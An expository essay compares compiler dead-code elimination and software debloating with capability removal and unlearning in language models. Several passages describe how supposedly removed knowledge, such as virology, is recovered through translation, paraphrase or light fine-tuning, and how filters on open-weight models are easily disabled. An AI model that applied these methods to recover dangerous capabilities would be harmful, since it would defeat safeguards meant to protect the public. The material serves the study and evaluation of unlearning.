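# Dead-code elimination and capability removal: when is something a model no longer does really gone?

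## What it means to remove code from a program or a capability from a model

Dead-code elimination is a routine step in building software. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions a processor can run, deletes code that cannot affect what the finished program does. Capability removal is a newer practice in artificial intelligence, in which a developer changes a language model so that it no longer does something it could do before, such as answer questions about dangerous viruses.

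If a compiler proves that nothing in a program can call a particular function, a named block of code, it can delete that function. The proof covers every possible run of the program, and the deletion removes the function's instructions from the file. If a developer trains a model until it stops giving right answers to a set of virology questions, the test results support the claim that the model no longer answers those questions correctly when they are asked in that way. They don't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or still has it and doesn't use it in its answers.

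Developers want to remove some knowledge from models because it could help a user build a weapon or break into computers. European privacy law also gives people a right to demand that companies erase their personal data, and *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) traces the early unlearning research mainly to that right. Copyright is a third motive, but *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah et al., 2026) points out that someone who asks a model's owner to stop it reproducing a song or a book may not know which passages in an enormous body of training text are responsible.

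### What a compiler deletes

Some dead code can never run, such as a statement after the line where a function returns. Other dead code runs, but its result is never used, such as a line that stores 25 in a variable that no later line reads. In languages such as C and C++, the compiler may delete both, because the language rules permit any change that preserves the program's observable behaviour. GCC's *Options That Control Optimization*, a manual page for a widely used free compiler, lists dead-code elimination among the steps that run by default at the lowest level of optimization and above. A programmer who wants to be sure of keeping an unused private function has to set a special option.

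To remove whole functions and variables, LLVM's *GlobalDCE.cpp*, a source file from another major compiler project, first marks the ones that the program obviously needs. It then marks everything those refer to, repeats this until it finds nothing new to mark, and deletes the rest. The obviously needed functions include any that code outside the file being compiled could call, whether or not such code exists.

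An undated blog post, *Removing Unused Code*, shows the effect of that rule with GCC. Its test program has a `main` function that only returns zero and a function called `unused` that prints a line of text and is never called. Even with optimization on, GCC kept `unused` in the finished program, because it compiles each source file separately and another file could have called the function. GCC removed the function when the blogger declared it private to its file. GCC also removed it when the blogger left the original source unchanged and set an option stating that the program had only one file.

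Nothing called `unused` in any of these versions, but that alone was never enough for the compiler to remove it. It needed a complete list of the places a call could come from. The next section explains how the compiler works through such a list.

### How a language model produces text

A language model has no separate block of code for each subject that a tool could mark or sweep up. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text a user supplies, the prompt, becomes a sequence of tokens, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers using the model's weights, which are stored values, often many billions of them, and carries information from earlier tokens over to later ones. At the end the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores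 into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software picks one token, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next.

Training sets a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, for instance to make a general model better at reading radiological images. Developers can also use fine-tuning to make a model worse at something, and someone else can use it to undo the change.

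This makes it hard to remove a capability. A question about viruses and a request for a poem go through the same layers and, in the simplest designs, through every weight in them, so no weight goes unused the way an uncalled function does. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly find and delete one piece of information in a model's weights like an entry in a database.

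Because $e^{z_i}$ is never zero, a model that samples from all of its probabilities could in principle produce any text by luck, including a correct answer. A capability therefore has to mean the ability to do a type of task, such as writing Perl or answering virology questions, at a rate well above chance, so making one particular answer improbable does not remove it.

### Unreached, unreachable, absent

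Suppose the developer asks the changed model a thousand virology questions, and it does no better than guessing. The capability is then *unreached*, meaning that no input tried so far has produced it. A colleague then translates the questions into another language, and the model answers them correctly. The first result was accurate, but it covered only questions in the original language. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) lists paraphrase and translation among the simple changes that often recover supposedly forgotten content.

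A capability is *unreachable* if no input the deployed system accepts, in any language or disguise, will produce it. Trying prompts one by one cannot establish this, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different prompts of exactly twenty tokens. The developer needs an argument that also covers the untried prompts, as the compiler's proof covers untried runs.

Even if the claim is true, it covers only the model's current weights. Suppose no prompt brings out the virology, but it returns after someone fine-tunes the model on a few pages of elementary biology that contain none of the answers. Suppose also that a model that never learned virology still does no better than guessing after the same fine-tuning. The first model must then have retained something the second never had. A capability is *absent* only if it is no easier to bring out, even by changing the weights, than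 in a model that never learned it. The definition needs this comparison because a capable model can learn virology from enough textbooks, whatever its history.

Knowledge supplied in the prompt complicates this ordering. If a user pastes in a textbook chapter, a model with none of that knowledge in its weights can still answer correctly. Bogen and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this "ununlearning". A model that never learned virology would also do better with the chapter, so these answers aren't evidence of leftover knowledge. But they do mean that the absence of knowledge from the weights doesn't guarantee that the model will fail to answer.

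Researchers draw these lines in different places, sometimes using the same words. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased when no prompt, password or trigger recovers it while the weights stay fixed, and acknowledges that light fine-tuning can bring some of it back. Knowledge erased in this sense is at most unreachable, and because the criterion is tested by trying prompts, the tests show only that the knowledge was unreached. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) uses a much stricter standard for "true forgetting". The model must behave like one trained from scratch without the data, and the defence must hold even against an attacker who has the weights. The survey calls this an open challenge for large language models.

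A compiler deletes a function only after establishing that it is unreachable. The function is then absent from the finished program, and anyone who has only that program must write the function again to get it back. A model developer usually works in the reverse order, changing the weights first and then looking for evidence that the capability is unreachable.

### Suppression and removal

A developer can block an answer without removing the model's capability to produce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the system built around it, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. One of these components may be a filter that blocks harmful prompts before they reach the model or harmful outputs before they reach the user. The filter does not change the model's weights, and it may even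 add to what the system contains. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter against pictures of Spiderman must be able to identify Spiderman, so it was probably trained on pictures of him.

Refusal training fine-tunes a model to decline certain requests or to reply that it does not know. This changes the weights, but it targets the model's replies, so the model can keep everything it would need to give its old answers.

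Unlearning is further training or editing of a trained model that is meant to remove chosen knowledge or skills. The result may instead be *suppression*, which stops a capability from showing but leaves what underlies it in the weights. Some methods are designed only to suppress capabilities. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, calls suppression the more pragmatic choice because full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee.

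Whether suppression is enough depends on the purpose. Yoon and colleagues accept that it is often enough when the only concern is what users see. Bogen and colleagues add that suppressing output would probably not satisfy a law that requires removing particular training data, though it might satisfy other laws. When the concern is misuse, the answer depends on what the person trying to recover the capability is able to do.

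### Who can change the weights

A hosted model runs on its developer's machines, and users send it prompts through a website or a programming interface. The developer can keep filters in place, watch for abuse and withdraw a version that turns out badly. Because users control only the input, making a capability unreachable from any input would be a very good result. However, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that most commercial providers also sell fine-tuning, so users can sometimes change more than the input.

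An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are released. After release, the developer can no longer see what people do with the model, and one person who fine-tunes the safeguards away can pass the altered copy on to everyone else. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, which for now concentrates this risk among well-resourced actors.

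Filters offer little protection when a model's weights are open. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls disabling them trivial, and holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to examine the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. In the terms used above, "any input the deployed system accepts" restricts little once the attacker deploys the system, so the remaining question is whether the capability is absent from the model. A compiler keeps a function that code in another file might call, and someone who holds open weights can do more than any such caller because they can rewrite the program.

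### The never-exposed model

Testing whether a capability is gone requires a baseline. The usual one is a never-exposed model, which a developer trains in the same way as the original but without the *forget set*, the data whose influence is to be removed. The rest of the data is the *retain set*, on which the removal should leave performance unchanged.

Yoon and colleagues give the formal version. Let $D$ be the full training data, $F$ the forget set and $R = D \setminus F$ what is left. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data end with different weights, and the comparison has to be between distributions of models. Write $\Theta_R$ for a model trained on $R$ alone, $\Theta'$ for the unlearned model and $\mathcal{L}$ for the distribution of each. Unlearning is exact if

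$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

and approximate if the distance between the two distributions is at most some tolerance $\tau$. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim at this standard, which excludes a good deal of what currently goes by the name.

The definition does not specify a distance measure, which could compare the models' weights or their behaviour on some set of prompts. Two models that behave alike on every prompt in the set may still behave differently after an hour of fine-tuning, so a small behavioural distance does not show that the forget set's influence is gone. Yoon and colleagues therefore ask for recovery tests as well. If harmless further training brings the material back in the unlearned model but not in the reference model, the unlearned model still had some influence from the forget set.

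A reference model also shows what score to aim for, which is not necessarily the lowest. A model never exposed to a book still gets a quarter of four-option questions about it right by guessing, and sometimes says something sensible about it. A model that refuses every question scores zero, so it behaves very differently from one that never saw the book. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) defines success as matching a model retrained without the Harry Potter books. With the component that stored the books switched off, the original model predicted their text about as well as the retrained one.

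Comparing the model with one that never trained on the removed data matters most when the model learned skills it can use beyond the examples in that data. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to make the model unlearn them. The model might stop reproducing those solutions and still be better at mathematics in general for having trained on them. The developer can tell how much of that skill came from the solutions only by comparing the model with one that never trained on them.

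This standard also has weaknesses. A model that was never exposed to the forget set may still have learned the capability, unless the forget set contains all the training data that could teach it. Bogen and colleagues point to CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers kept all copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse out of its training data. He still appeared in people's personal photographs, and the model can generate him.

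A more common problem is that the reference model does not exist. Retraining a large model from scratch is usually too expensive, and Liu doubts that anyone will find a language model that has never seen a Wikipedia article. Yoon and colleagues reply that the cost of a test does not change what a claim means. They accept substitutes, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before the model was trained on the forget set, so long as researchers say what the substitute stands for. TOFU, a benchmark that Liu describes, avoids the problem by fine-tuning a model on profiles of fictional authors that GPT-4 invented. The model from before the fine-tuning can then serve as the reference model that never saw the data. The comparison is clean, but it covers only knowledge added late and in small quantity, and Liu considers fine-tuning data much easier to unlearn than anything a model learned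 in pre-training.

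## How a compiler proves that code is dead

A compiler begins by mapping the routes execution could take. It divides each function into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that execution enters only at the top and leaves only at the bottom, and notes which blocks could follow each one. The result is a *control-flow graph*, with blocks as nodes and possible jumps as edges. A block that ends in an `if` has two outgoing edges, and one that ends in `return` has none.

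Unreachable blocks are easy to find on this graph. In the method described in lecture slides from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), the compiler starts at the entry block and follows every edge, marking each block it reaches, and then removes the unmarked blocks. This removes a statement after a `return`, because no edge leads to it.

Every run of the program follows some path through the graph, so a block that the walk never reaches can't execute on any input. But at an `if`, the walk takes both branches without checking whether the condition can ever be true, so it also covers paths that no run could follow. A path is *feasible* if some input can make the program follow it. Code that lies only on infeasible paths is also dead, but the walk marks it as reachable, so the compiler keeps it.

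### Code whose result nothing uses

The walk also keeps code that runs to no effect. Finding that takes a second analysis, called liveness. A variable is *live* at a point in the program if some path from there reads its present value before overwriting it. If a variable is not live just after an assignment to it, the assignment is dead, provided it does nothing else. Take a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n* and prints twice the total:

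```
block 1:  n = read_number()
          total = 0
          x = 25
block 2:  if n == 0, go to block 4
block 3:  total = total + n
          n = n - 1
          go to block 2
block 4:  x = total * 2
          print(x)
```

To tell whether `x = 25` matters, the compiler has to work out whether `x` can still hold that 25 when block 4 reads it. Searching the text for `x` isn't enough, because the search would find the read in block 4 whether or not the 25 can reach it.

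For each block $b$, let $\text{use}(b)$ be the variables that the block reads before writing them, and $\text{def}(b)$ the variables it writes. Then

$$\text{live-in}(b) = \text{use}(b) \cup (\text{live-out}(b) \setminus \text{def}(b))$$

$$\text{live-out}(b) = \bigcup_{s\,\in\,\text{successors}(b)} \text{live-in}(s)$$

A variable is live on entry to a block if the block reads it, or if it is live on exit and the block doesn't overwrite it. It is live on exit if it is live on entry to any block that could come next.

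The loop makes these equations circular, since block 2 depends on block 3 and block 3 on block 2. The compiler therefore starts with every set empty and applies the equations over and over until nothing changes, a state called a fixed point. Working backwards from block 4 gives this:

| Block | use | def | live-out, pass 1 | live-in, pass 1 | live-out, pass 2 | live-in, pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
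| 4 | total | x | none | total | none | total |
| 3 | n, total | n, total | none | n, total | n, total | n, total |
| 2 | n | none | n, total | n, total | n, total | n, total |
| 1 | none | n, total, x | n, total | none | n, total | none |

A third pass changes nothing, so the calculation stops. It always stops eventually, because the sets only grow and a program has finitely many variables. The compiler can delete `x = 25` because `x` is not in block 1's live-out set and nothing later in the block reads it. Even if nothing used `n`, the compiler could remove only the variable from the first line. It would have to keep the call to `read_number()` because the call has a side effect, consuming a line of input.

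Deleting one dead line often makes other code dead. If the dead line had been `x = 3 * y` and nothing else used `y`, deleting it would have made the code that computed `y` dead too.

The equations are conservative, so they keep some dead code. Suppose the loop also contained `count = count + 1` and nothing printed `count`. Each iteration reads the value from the previous one, so `count` is live by the definition above, even though it never affects the output. A stronger version of the analysis catches this by starting with the assumption that every instruction is dead. It then marks instructions as live the way LLVM marks functions, beginning with those that have an outside effect, such as `print`.

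### Ruling out a branch

To remove code behind an `if`, the compiler has to show that the condition always has the same result. The standard method is sparse conditional constant propagation, which Wegman and Zadeck describe in *Constant Propagation with Conditional Branches* (1991). The algorithm tracks what can be established about each variable and which edges of the control-flow graph a run could take, and it uses each to refine the other.

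Every variable holds one of three kinds of entry. The symbol $\top$ means that no value has turned up yet, a constant such as 0 means that every value so far has been 0, and $\bot$ means that the compiler can't guarantee a constant. Where two paths join, their entries combine by these rules:

$$\top \sqcap v = v, \qquad c \sqcap c = c, \qquad c \sqcap d = \bot \;\; (c \neq d), \qquad \bot \sqcap v = \bot$$

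At the start every entry is $\top$ and every edge counts as impossible. The algorithm then traces the program from its first instruction, and counts an edge as possible only when something forces it to. Consider a server with a debugging feature that writes out the contents of its memory:

```
debug = 0
while requests remain:
    if debug != 0:
        dump_memory()
        debug = read_flag()
    serve_next_request()
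```

The first line gives `debug` the entry 0. Two edges meet at the top of the loop, one from the first line and one from the end of the loop. The algorithm still treats the second edge as impossible, so that edge contributes $\top$, and $0 \sqcap \top = 0$. The condition `0 != 0` is false, so the algorithm marks only the edge that skips the dump as possible. It continues to `serve_next_request()` and then back to the top of the loop, along an edge that is now possible and carries the value 0. Since $0 \sqcap 0 = 0$, the entry doesn't change and the algorithm stops. It never marked the edge into the guarded block as possible, so the compiler deletes the block and the test. Nothing then reads `debug`, so the compiler deletes the first line too.

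The algorithm can prove that the guarded block is dead because it starts by assuming the block can't run. The block contains the only line that could change `debug`, and the program enters it only if `debug` has already changed. An analysis that started by assuming the block might run would have to allow for `read_flag()` changing `debug`, so it would conclude that `debug` could be anything and keep the block. Wegman and Zadeck point out that alternating between constant propagation and unreachable-code removal can't always match the combined version. The combined algorithm must run to the end, because its optimistic starting assumption means that intermediate results may be wrong.

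If the first line is changed to `debug = read_flag()`, the program reads the value from outside, so the compiler can't evaluate it in advance. Wegman and Zadeck's rule is to assign $\bot$ to any such value immediately. The compiler then treats both branches as reachable, so the call to `dump_memory()` stays in the finished program.

The compiler keeps the call even if the operators have ten years of logs in which the flag was never set. The logs show only that the call hasn't been reached, and it would be reached if somebody set the flag. Some tools do remove code based on such logs, but they don't prove that the code is dead, so unlike a compiler they risk removing code that a later run needs.

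A short argument shows that the algorithm never deletes live code. Suppose a run does something that the finished analysis rules out, and consider the first time this happens. If the run took an edge marked impossible, the variables in the condition leading to it still agreed with the analysis, so the algorithm would have evaluated the condition correctly and marked the edge possible. If instead a variable took a value that the analysis excluded, the assignment that produced it used values that still agreed with the analysis, so the algorithm would have computed the right result. Neither case can happen, so no such run exists. The argument doesn't depend on any particular input, so it also covers inputs that nobody has tried.

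The algorithm is also fast because an entry can drop at most twice, from $\top$ to a constant and from a constant to $\bot$, so nothing has to be reconsidered more than a few times. Wegman and Zadeck expected the running time to grow in proportion to the size of the program in practice. In July 2001, the GCC project announced a version for its compiler, contributed by Daniel Berlin and Jeff Law (GCC, 2001).

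### Why some dead code always survives

No compiler can find all dead code. Suppose there were a perfect checker, a program that could correctly label any line of any program "dead" or "alive". Then a program could run the checker on its own last line and execute that line only if the checker returned "dead". The line would run if the checker returned "dead" and never run if it returned "alive". Either answer would be wrong, so a perfect checker can't exist.

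Alan Turing used a similar construction in 1936 to show that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. This is the halting problem. Deciding whether code is dead is at least as hard, because a line placed after a calculation is reachable only if the calculation finishes. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none do. Rice's theorem covers properties such as "never prints a password" and "always returns zero".

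These theorems concern programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle one could check them all, but a single kilobyte of memory already has $2^{8192}$ states. A language model with fixed weights and limits on prompt and answer length is also a finite calculation. Proving things about it is hard because of its size, which Rice's theorem doesn't address.

The theorems rule out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that is right about many programs and gives no answer for the rest. A compiler uses a *sound analysis*, which marks code as dead only when it is, so some dead code is kept. Suppose a program tries combinations of positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, one after another, and calls a function if it finds $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$. Mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century that no such numbers exist, so with exact arithmetic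 the call is dead. A compiler has no rule that covers this case, so it keeps the call.

When a compiler deletes a block, that is strong evidence that the block was dead, but a block it keeps may still be unreachable.

### How much GCC and LLVM miss

Counting the dead code that compilers miss requires knowing which code is dead, which no tool can determine in general. In *Finding Missed Optimizations through the Lens of Dead Code Elimination*, Theodoridis and colleagues (2022) put a marker, a call to a differently named function, in each block of a test program, compiled the program, and checked which calls remained. A marker left in a dead block means the compiler missed a deletion. The study led to 84 bug reports for GCC and LLVM, 62 of which developers had confirmed or fixed by publication.

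A write-up in Chinese, *DCE-Artifact源码实验* (2022), reran the study's published code on 10,000 programs from Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They contained about 2.8 million dead blocks. The table gives the share that each compiler left in the finished program, from no optimization (O0) to the most aggressive setting (O3):

| Setting | GCC | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| O0 | 85.2% | 83.8% |
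| O1 | 8.2% | 5.2% |
| O2 | 5.7% | 4.4% |
| O3 | 5.6% | 4.3% |

Most of the dead blocks that a compiler missed at O3 were missed because they came after another dead block that it had already failed to remove. Only about 1.5% of all the dead blocks, or slightly less, were missed for a reason of their own.

In the rerun, dead blocks were identified by running each program once and seeing which markers printed their names. One run is enough because Csmith's programs take no input, and Theodoridis and Su (2024), in *Refined Input, Degraded Output*, explain that a single run of a program with no input and no randomness shows everything it can ever do. It would be poor evidence for an ordinary program. A blog post, *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code*, makes the same observation about Csmith, that the code that didn't run (unreached, in the previous section's terms) is exactly the code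 that can't run (unreachable).

Random programs contain far more dead code than people write, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to ordinary software. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary software in *Seeking Evidence of Further Optimization*. They examined the 219 projects that LLVM's developers use to measure the effect of compiler changes and found 31,616 missed optimizations of all kinds, not only dead code.

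A compiler can also prove less at a higher optimization setting or with more information. In the rerun, GCC at O3 kept 308 dead blocks that it had removed at a lower setting, and LLVM kept 456. Theodoridis and Su added true statements to programs that a compiler already handled well. GCC had reduced one such program to a few instructions, but it produced dozens after they added the fact that a certain variable always lay between 1 and 65,535. They reported 59 such cases in the two compilers, and developers confirmed or fixed 55. *Finding Missed Code Size Optimizations in Compilers using LLMs* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which GCC reduced a loop to a constant but no longer did so after two conditions that never hold were added to the code. An older version of GCC reduced the loop even with those conditions.

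Sometimes a compiler proves that nothing can call a function but still leaves it in the output. Biener (2021), a GCC developer, explained one such case in reply to a bug report. The program twice called a small function that did its work only if a certain variable was non-zero, which it never was. At O3, GCC copied the test into the main program, determined that it always failed, and removed both calls. The function's body stayed in the output, although nothing called it anymore. Biener still thought the O3 code was better overall, which is reasonable by a compiler's standards because the leftover instructions never run.

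### What the proof takes for granted

A compiler's proof that code is dead applies to the program as its language defines it. The C standard does not define what happens after certain errors, such as reading through a null pointer (one that points nowhere), so compilers generally assume that these errors never occur. If a program reads through a pointer and checks on the next line whether the pointer was null, the compiler may delete the check, because the pointer cannot have been null in any run the standard defines. On a machine where the bad read happened to succeed, the deleted check would have caught the mistake.

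Programmers can also supply assumptions. In GCC and LLVM, they can insert a special instruction, `__builtin_unreachable()`, to promise that execution never reaches that point. *A Calculus for Unreachable Code* (2024) models how LLVM uses such promises. LLVM looks for blocks that end in the instruction and removes the commands and paths that lead to it. In one of Theodoridis and Su's examples, a function compares two numbers and returns a different result depending on whether the first is less than, equal to or greater than the second. If the programmer promises that the first number is never the smaller, GCC generates code with one conditional instruction instead of two.

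A developer who trusted the ten years of logs could use this to remove the memory dump. They would add a line after `debug = read_flag()` promising that `debug` is always zero, and the compiler would delete the guarded call. The compiler's deduction would be valid, but its premise would still be a guess from past use. If someone ever set the flag, the language would guarantee nothing about what the program did next.

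Memory that holds secrets is a more awkward case, because here the compiler follows the rules and the programmer still loses. A careful programmer overwrites a password with zeros once the program has checked it:

```
read_password(password)
check(password)
fill password with zeros
return
```

Suppose a function stores a password in a local variable and overwrites it with zeros before returning. Nothing reads the zeros, and the variable ceases to exist when the function returns, so the last write is dead by the liveness equations and the compiler may delete it. The password then stays in memory, where an intruder could read it or a crash report could include it. C allows this because its definition of a program's observable behaviour covers output and a few other effects, but not what somebody could find by examining the machine's memory afterwards. Some systems provide a function for erasing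 memory that the compiler has to leave alone, such as `explicit_bzero` on OpenBSD.

Open-weight models have the same gap, because even a proof about a model's replies to prompts wouldn't cover what someone could do with its weights.

### Checking the compiler itself

A sound method can still have a faulty implementation. Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond a Joke*, looked for live code that compilers delete by mistake. They compiled the same program with two versions of a compiler and compared which marker calls survived. Where the results differed, they used symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for a value that would make the program reach a chosen line.

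Tu and colleagues found two bugs in LLVM. In a simplified version of one, the program reads a number and calls a function that loops forever only if the number is 153. LLVM up to version 11.0.1 wrongly treated the call as dead and deleted it, so with 153 as input the compiled program kept running when it should have hung. Other inputs did not trigger the bug. Tu and colleagues also ran two well-known generators of random test programs for the same length of time, 90 hours per configuration, and neither found a bug of this kind.

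One remedy is to prove the compiler correct. A team led by Xavier Leroy did this for CompCert, a C compiler, and had a program check the proof. They proved that if CompCert accepts a source program, and that program commits none of the errors C leaves undefined, the compiled version does only what the source program allows. The proof covers CompCert's removal of dead code, so a bug like LLVM's in that step would have made the proof fail. GCC and LLVM are much larger and have no such proof.

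Alive2 checks individual LLVM optimizations by comparing the code before and after each one and searching for an input on which the new version does something the old one didn't permit. In an example from the blog post *Alive2 Part 2*, the original code tests `x` and then tests `y` only if `x` is true, while the optimized code tests both at once. If `x` is false and `y` is a "poison" value, LLVM's term for the result of certain disallowed operations, the original is well defined because it never tests `y`, but the new version branches on `y`, which is undefined behavior. Alive2 therefore rejects the change. It checks only a limited number of loop repetitions, so a clean result covers less than CompCert's theorem does.

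Both tools check that the new program has only behaviors the old one allowed. Neither can detect whether the language's definition left out something the programmer cared about, so a compiler with a flawless proof could still delete the code that wipes a password from memory.

### Removing something that still works

Unlike dead-code elimination, capability removal is supposed to change behavior that a user could notice. A model that answers virology questions has a live capability by any definition, because thousands of feasible inputs bring it out. A compiler would be right to keep code like that, and even a perfect analysis of the model could only show that the capability is in use.

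Removing a feature from a program is a closer match, and it takes two steps. Suppose a photo program can send pictures by e-mail. A menu item calls `share()`, which calls `compress()` to shrink the picture and `connect()` to reach the mail server. The command for saving pictures also uses `compress()`. First the developer deletes the menu item. This deliberately changes the program's behaviour, and no analysis could have justified it, because the decision depends on what the developer wants the program to do. Then the developer recompiles the program. If the compiler can see the whole program, it finds that `share()` and `connect()` can no longer be reached and deletes them. It keeps `compress()`, which saving still needs. The compiler guarantees only that this second step preserves the behaviour of the program as it stood after the first.

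Mistakes in the first step tend to be visible. If a forgotten keyboard shortcut also calls `share()`, the walk reaches it through the shortcut and everything stays in. The developer can list the functions in the finished file, see `share` among them, and trace what still refers to it.

A filter or refusal training resembles the first step, but it blocks only the ways of asking that the developer thought of, and the developer has no complete list of the others. The second step has no ready counterpart. A procedure would have to mark every weight needed for the tasks the model should still do, and find that the weights behind its virology knowledge are unmarked. In an ordinary model, the remaining tasks use practically all the weights, so everything is marked, much as `compress()` was. Unlearning tries to do both steps in one operation, and if only the first succeeds, the capability is only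 suppressed.

Even if such marking were possible in a model, borrowing the compiler's standard would raise a further difficulty. Soundness guarantees that a compiler deletes only dead code, not that it deletes all of it, so GCC could leave behind the function in Biener's example and still be sound. This suits someone who wants a program to keep working, because a missing function does much more harm than a few wasted bytes. Someone removing knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous has the opposite priority. They might accept losing some harmless biology to be sure that none of the dangerous knowledge remained, and a compiler's proof doesn't provide that assurance.

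## What happens when programs are cut on the evidence of use

A compiler keeps any code it can't prove dead, even if nobody has run it for ten years. A *debloating* tool takes a program and a description of how somebody uses it, often a set of test runs, and deletes the code that this use doesn't seem to need. The usual aim is security, because an attacker can't exploit a bug in code that is no longer there.

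Testing an unlearned model with prompts is more like cutting code on the evidence of use than like a compiler's proof. In both cases, the developer sees that some inputs failed to reach something and draws a conclusion about all the others. But a mistake about code removes a function someone needs and breaks the program, while a mistake about a model leaves it with the virology knowledge it seemed to have lost.

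In *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023) divide unneeded code into two types. Type I is code that no user of the program needs, such as library functions that the program never calls. Type II is code that some users need and others don't. Support for an obsolete image format, for example, is unneeded only for people who never open such files, so somebody has to specify which features to keep.

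### Deleting whatever the tests allow

*Effective Program Debloating via Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents CHISEL, a tool that takes a test script as its specification. The script for `tar`, a Unix archiving program, packs two files into an archive, deletes the originals, unpacks the archive and checks that both files are back. It also tries the unwanted features, but checks only that the program doesn't crash.

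CHISEL removes pieces of the source code, runs the script on what remains, and keeps the deletion if the script passes. Write $O$ for the script, $P^*$ for the reduced program and $P^* \setminus s$ for that program without statement $s$. CHISEL stops when

$$O(P^*) = \text{pass} \quad\text{and}\quad O(P^* \setminus s) = \text{fail for every remaining statement } s$$

Trying deletions blindly is slow, so CHISEL uses earlier failures to estimate which statements the script needs and tries the more promising deletions first. For `mkdir`, which creates folders, this cut the number of trials from 5,169 to 1,174.

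Heo and colleagues ran CHISEL on ten Unix programs, which together contain about 172,000 statements by the University of Pennsylvania's published counts for the benchmark. A static analysis first removed unreachable code, leaving 55,848 statements, and CHISEL then cut these to 6,111. Static analysis reduced the deletion program `rm` from 27,695 statements to 3,470, and CHISEL's testing reduced it to 73. A handwritten minimal version has 89 statements.

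The project's page at the University of Pennsylvania describes the result as "guaranteed to be correct with respect to the given specification" and therefore robust. Robustness follows only if the script covers everything the user will ever do. CHISEL stops only when it has removed every statement that no test requires, so a gap in the script can lead it to delete code the user needs. In the search program `grep`, one function adds items to a list, first checking whether the list is full and allocating more memory if it is. CHISEL deleted the check, so the shortened function works until the list fills up and then writes past the end.

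Heo and colleagues anticipated this problem. They run the reduced program on random inputs, add any that crash it to the script, and run CHISEL again. This restored the check in `grep`. The process usually settles within three rounds, but they acknowledge that it may be incomplete.

For *RAZOR* (2019), Qian, Hu and colleagues later obtained the test cases from CHISEL's developers and ran them on the reduced programs. Only three of the ten programs passed all their tests. The compression program `bzip2` decompressed files whatever option the user gave, `gzip` went into an endless loop, `grep` found matches without printing them, and `rm` failed two of its four tests. Qian and colleagues traced some of these failures to the test scripts, which discarded the program's output and counted a run as successful if it hit a short time limit, so a program that printed nothing or hung could pass. CHISEL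 had also deleted the fixes for three old security holes, although it removed six holes that were still open.

### Keeping code that the tests missed

Qian and colleagues' tool RAZOR works on the compiled program instead of its source code. It records which instructions run on the user's examples and which way each branch goes. Keeping only those instructions would remove too much, even for a user who repeats the same examples. Qian and colleagues describe an image reader that requests memory and adjusts the address if it isn't a multiple of 16. Whether the adjustment runs depends on which address the system supplies, so the same picture can take a different path through the program on another run.

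RAZOR therefore also keeps some code that didn't run, under one of four rules. The strictest adds no instructions and only permits new jumps between pieces of code that ran. The second also keeps paths that didn't run, if they call no functions. The third lets these paths call functions, as long as they use no library function that the examples didn't use. The loosest also accepts similar library functions, so if the program compared text with `strncmp` in the examples, a kept path may use `strcmp`.

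To test these rules, Qian and colleagues reduced the Firefox browser using 25 popular websites and tried the reduced version on 25 others. They did the same with Foxit Reader, a PDF viewer, using 15 documents for the reduction and 40 others for the test.

| Code kept besides what ran | Firefox code removed | Sites that failed, of 25 | Foxit code removed | Documents that failed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
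| None | 67.6% | 13 | 89.8% | 39 |
| New jumps only | 68.0% | 13 | 89.9% | 10 |
| Detours without calls | 63.1% | 2 | 89.4% | 5 |
| Detours without new library functions | 60.1% | 0 | 87.0% | 0 |
| Detours with similar library functions | 60.0% | 0 | 87.0% | 0 |

Much of the code that the examples missed was evidently close to code they had run, and keeping it had little downside. But the zeros for Firefox depended partly on which sites were in the test. Qian and colleagues repeated the experiment under the fourth row's rule with 20 other random splits of the 50 sites. In 14 of them at least one site failed, always WordPress, Twitch or AliExpress, so a clean result on one set of 25 sites was weak evidence that the browser needed no other code. Roughly 96% of the page loads still worked, which may be good enough for someone who can open the full browser when a page fails.

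When a program reduced by RAZOR reaches a branch that RAZOR has cut, it stops and records where it was. CHISEL has no such safeguard, so its programs may carry on without the missing check. RAZOR adds the reduced code to the file as a new section and keeps the original section, marked as non-executable, partly because programs sometimes store data there. Brown and colleagues found that for simple programs, RAZOR's output files were on average 17% larger than the originals. The reduced program can't run the old instructions, but anyone who has the file can still read them, so this is suppression in the sense used earlier for models.

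### Two kinds of mistake

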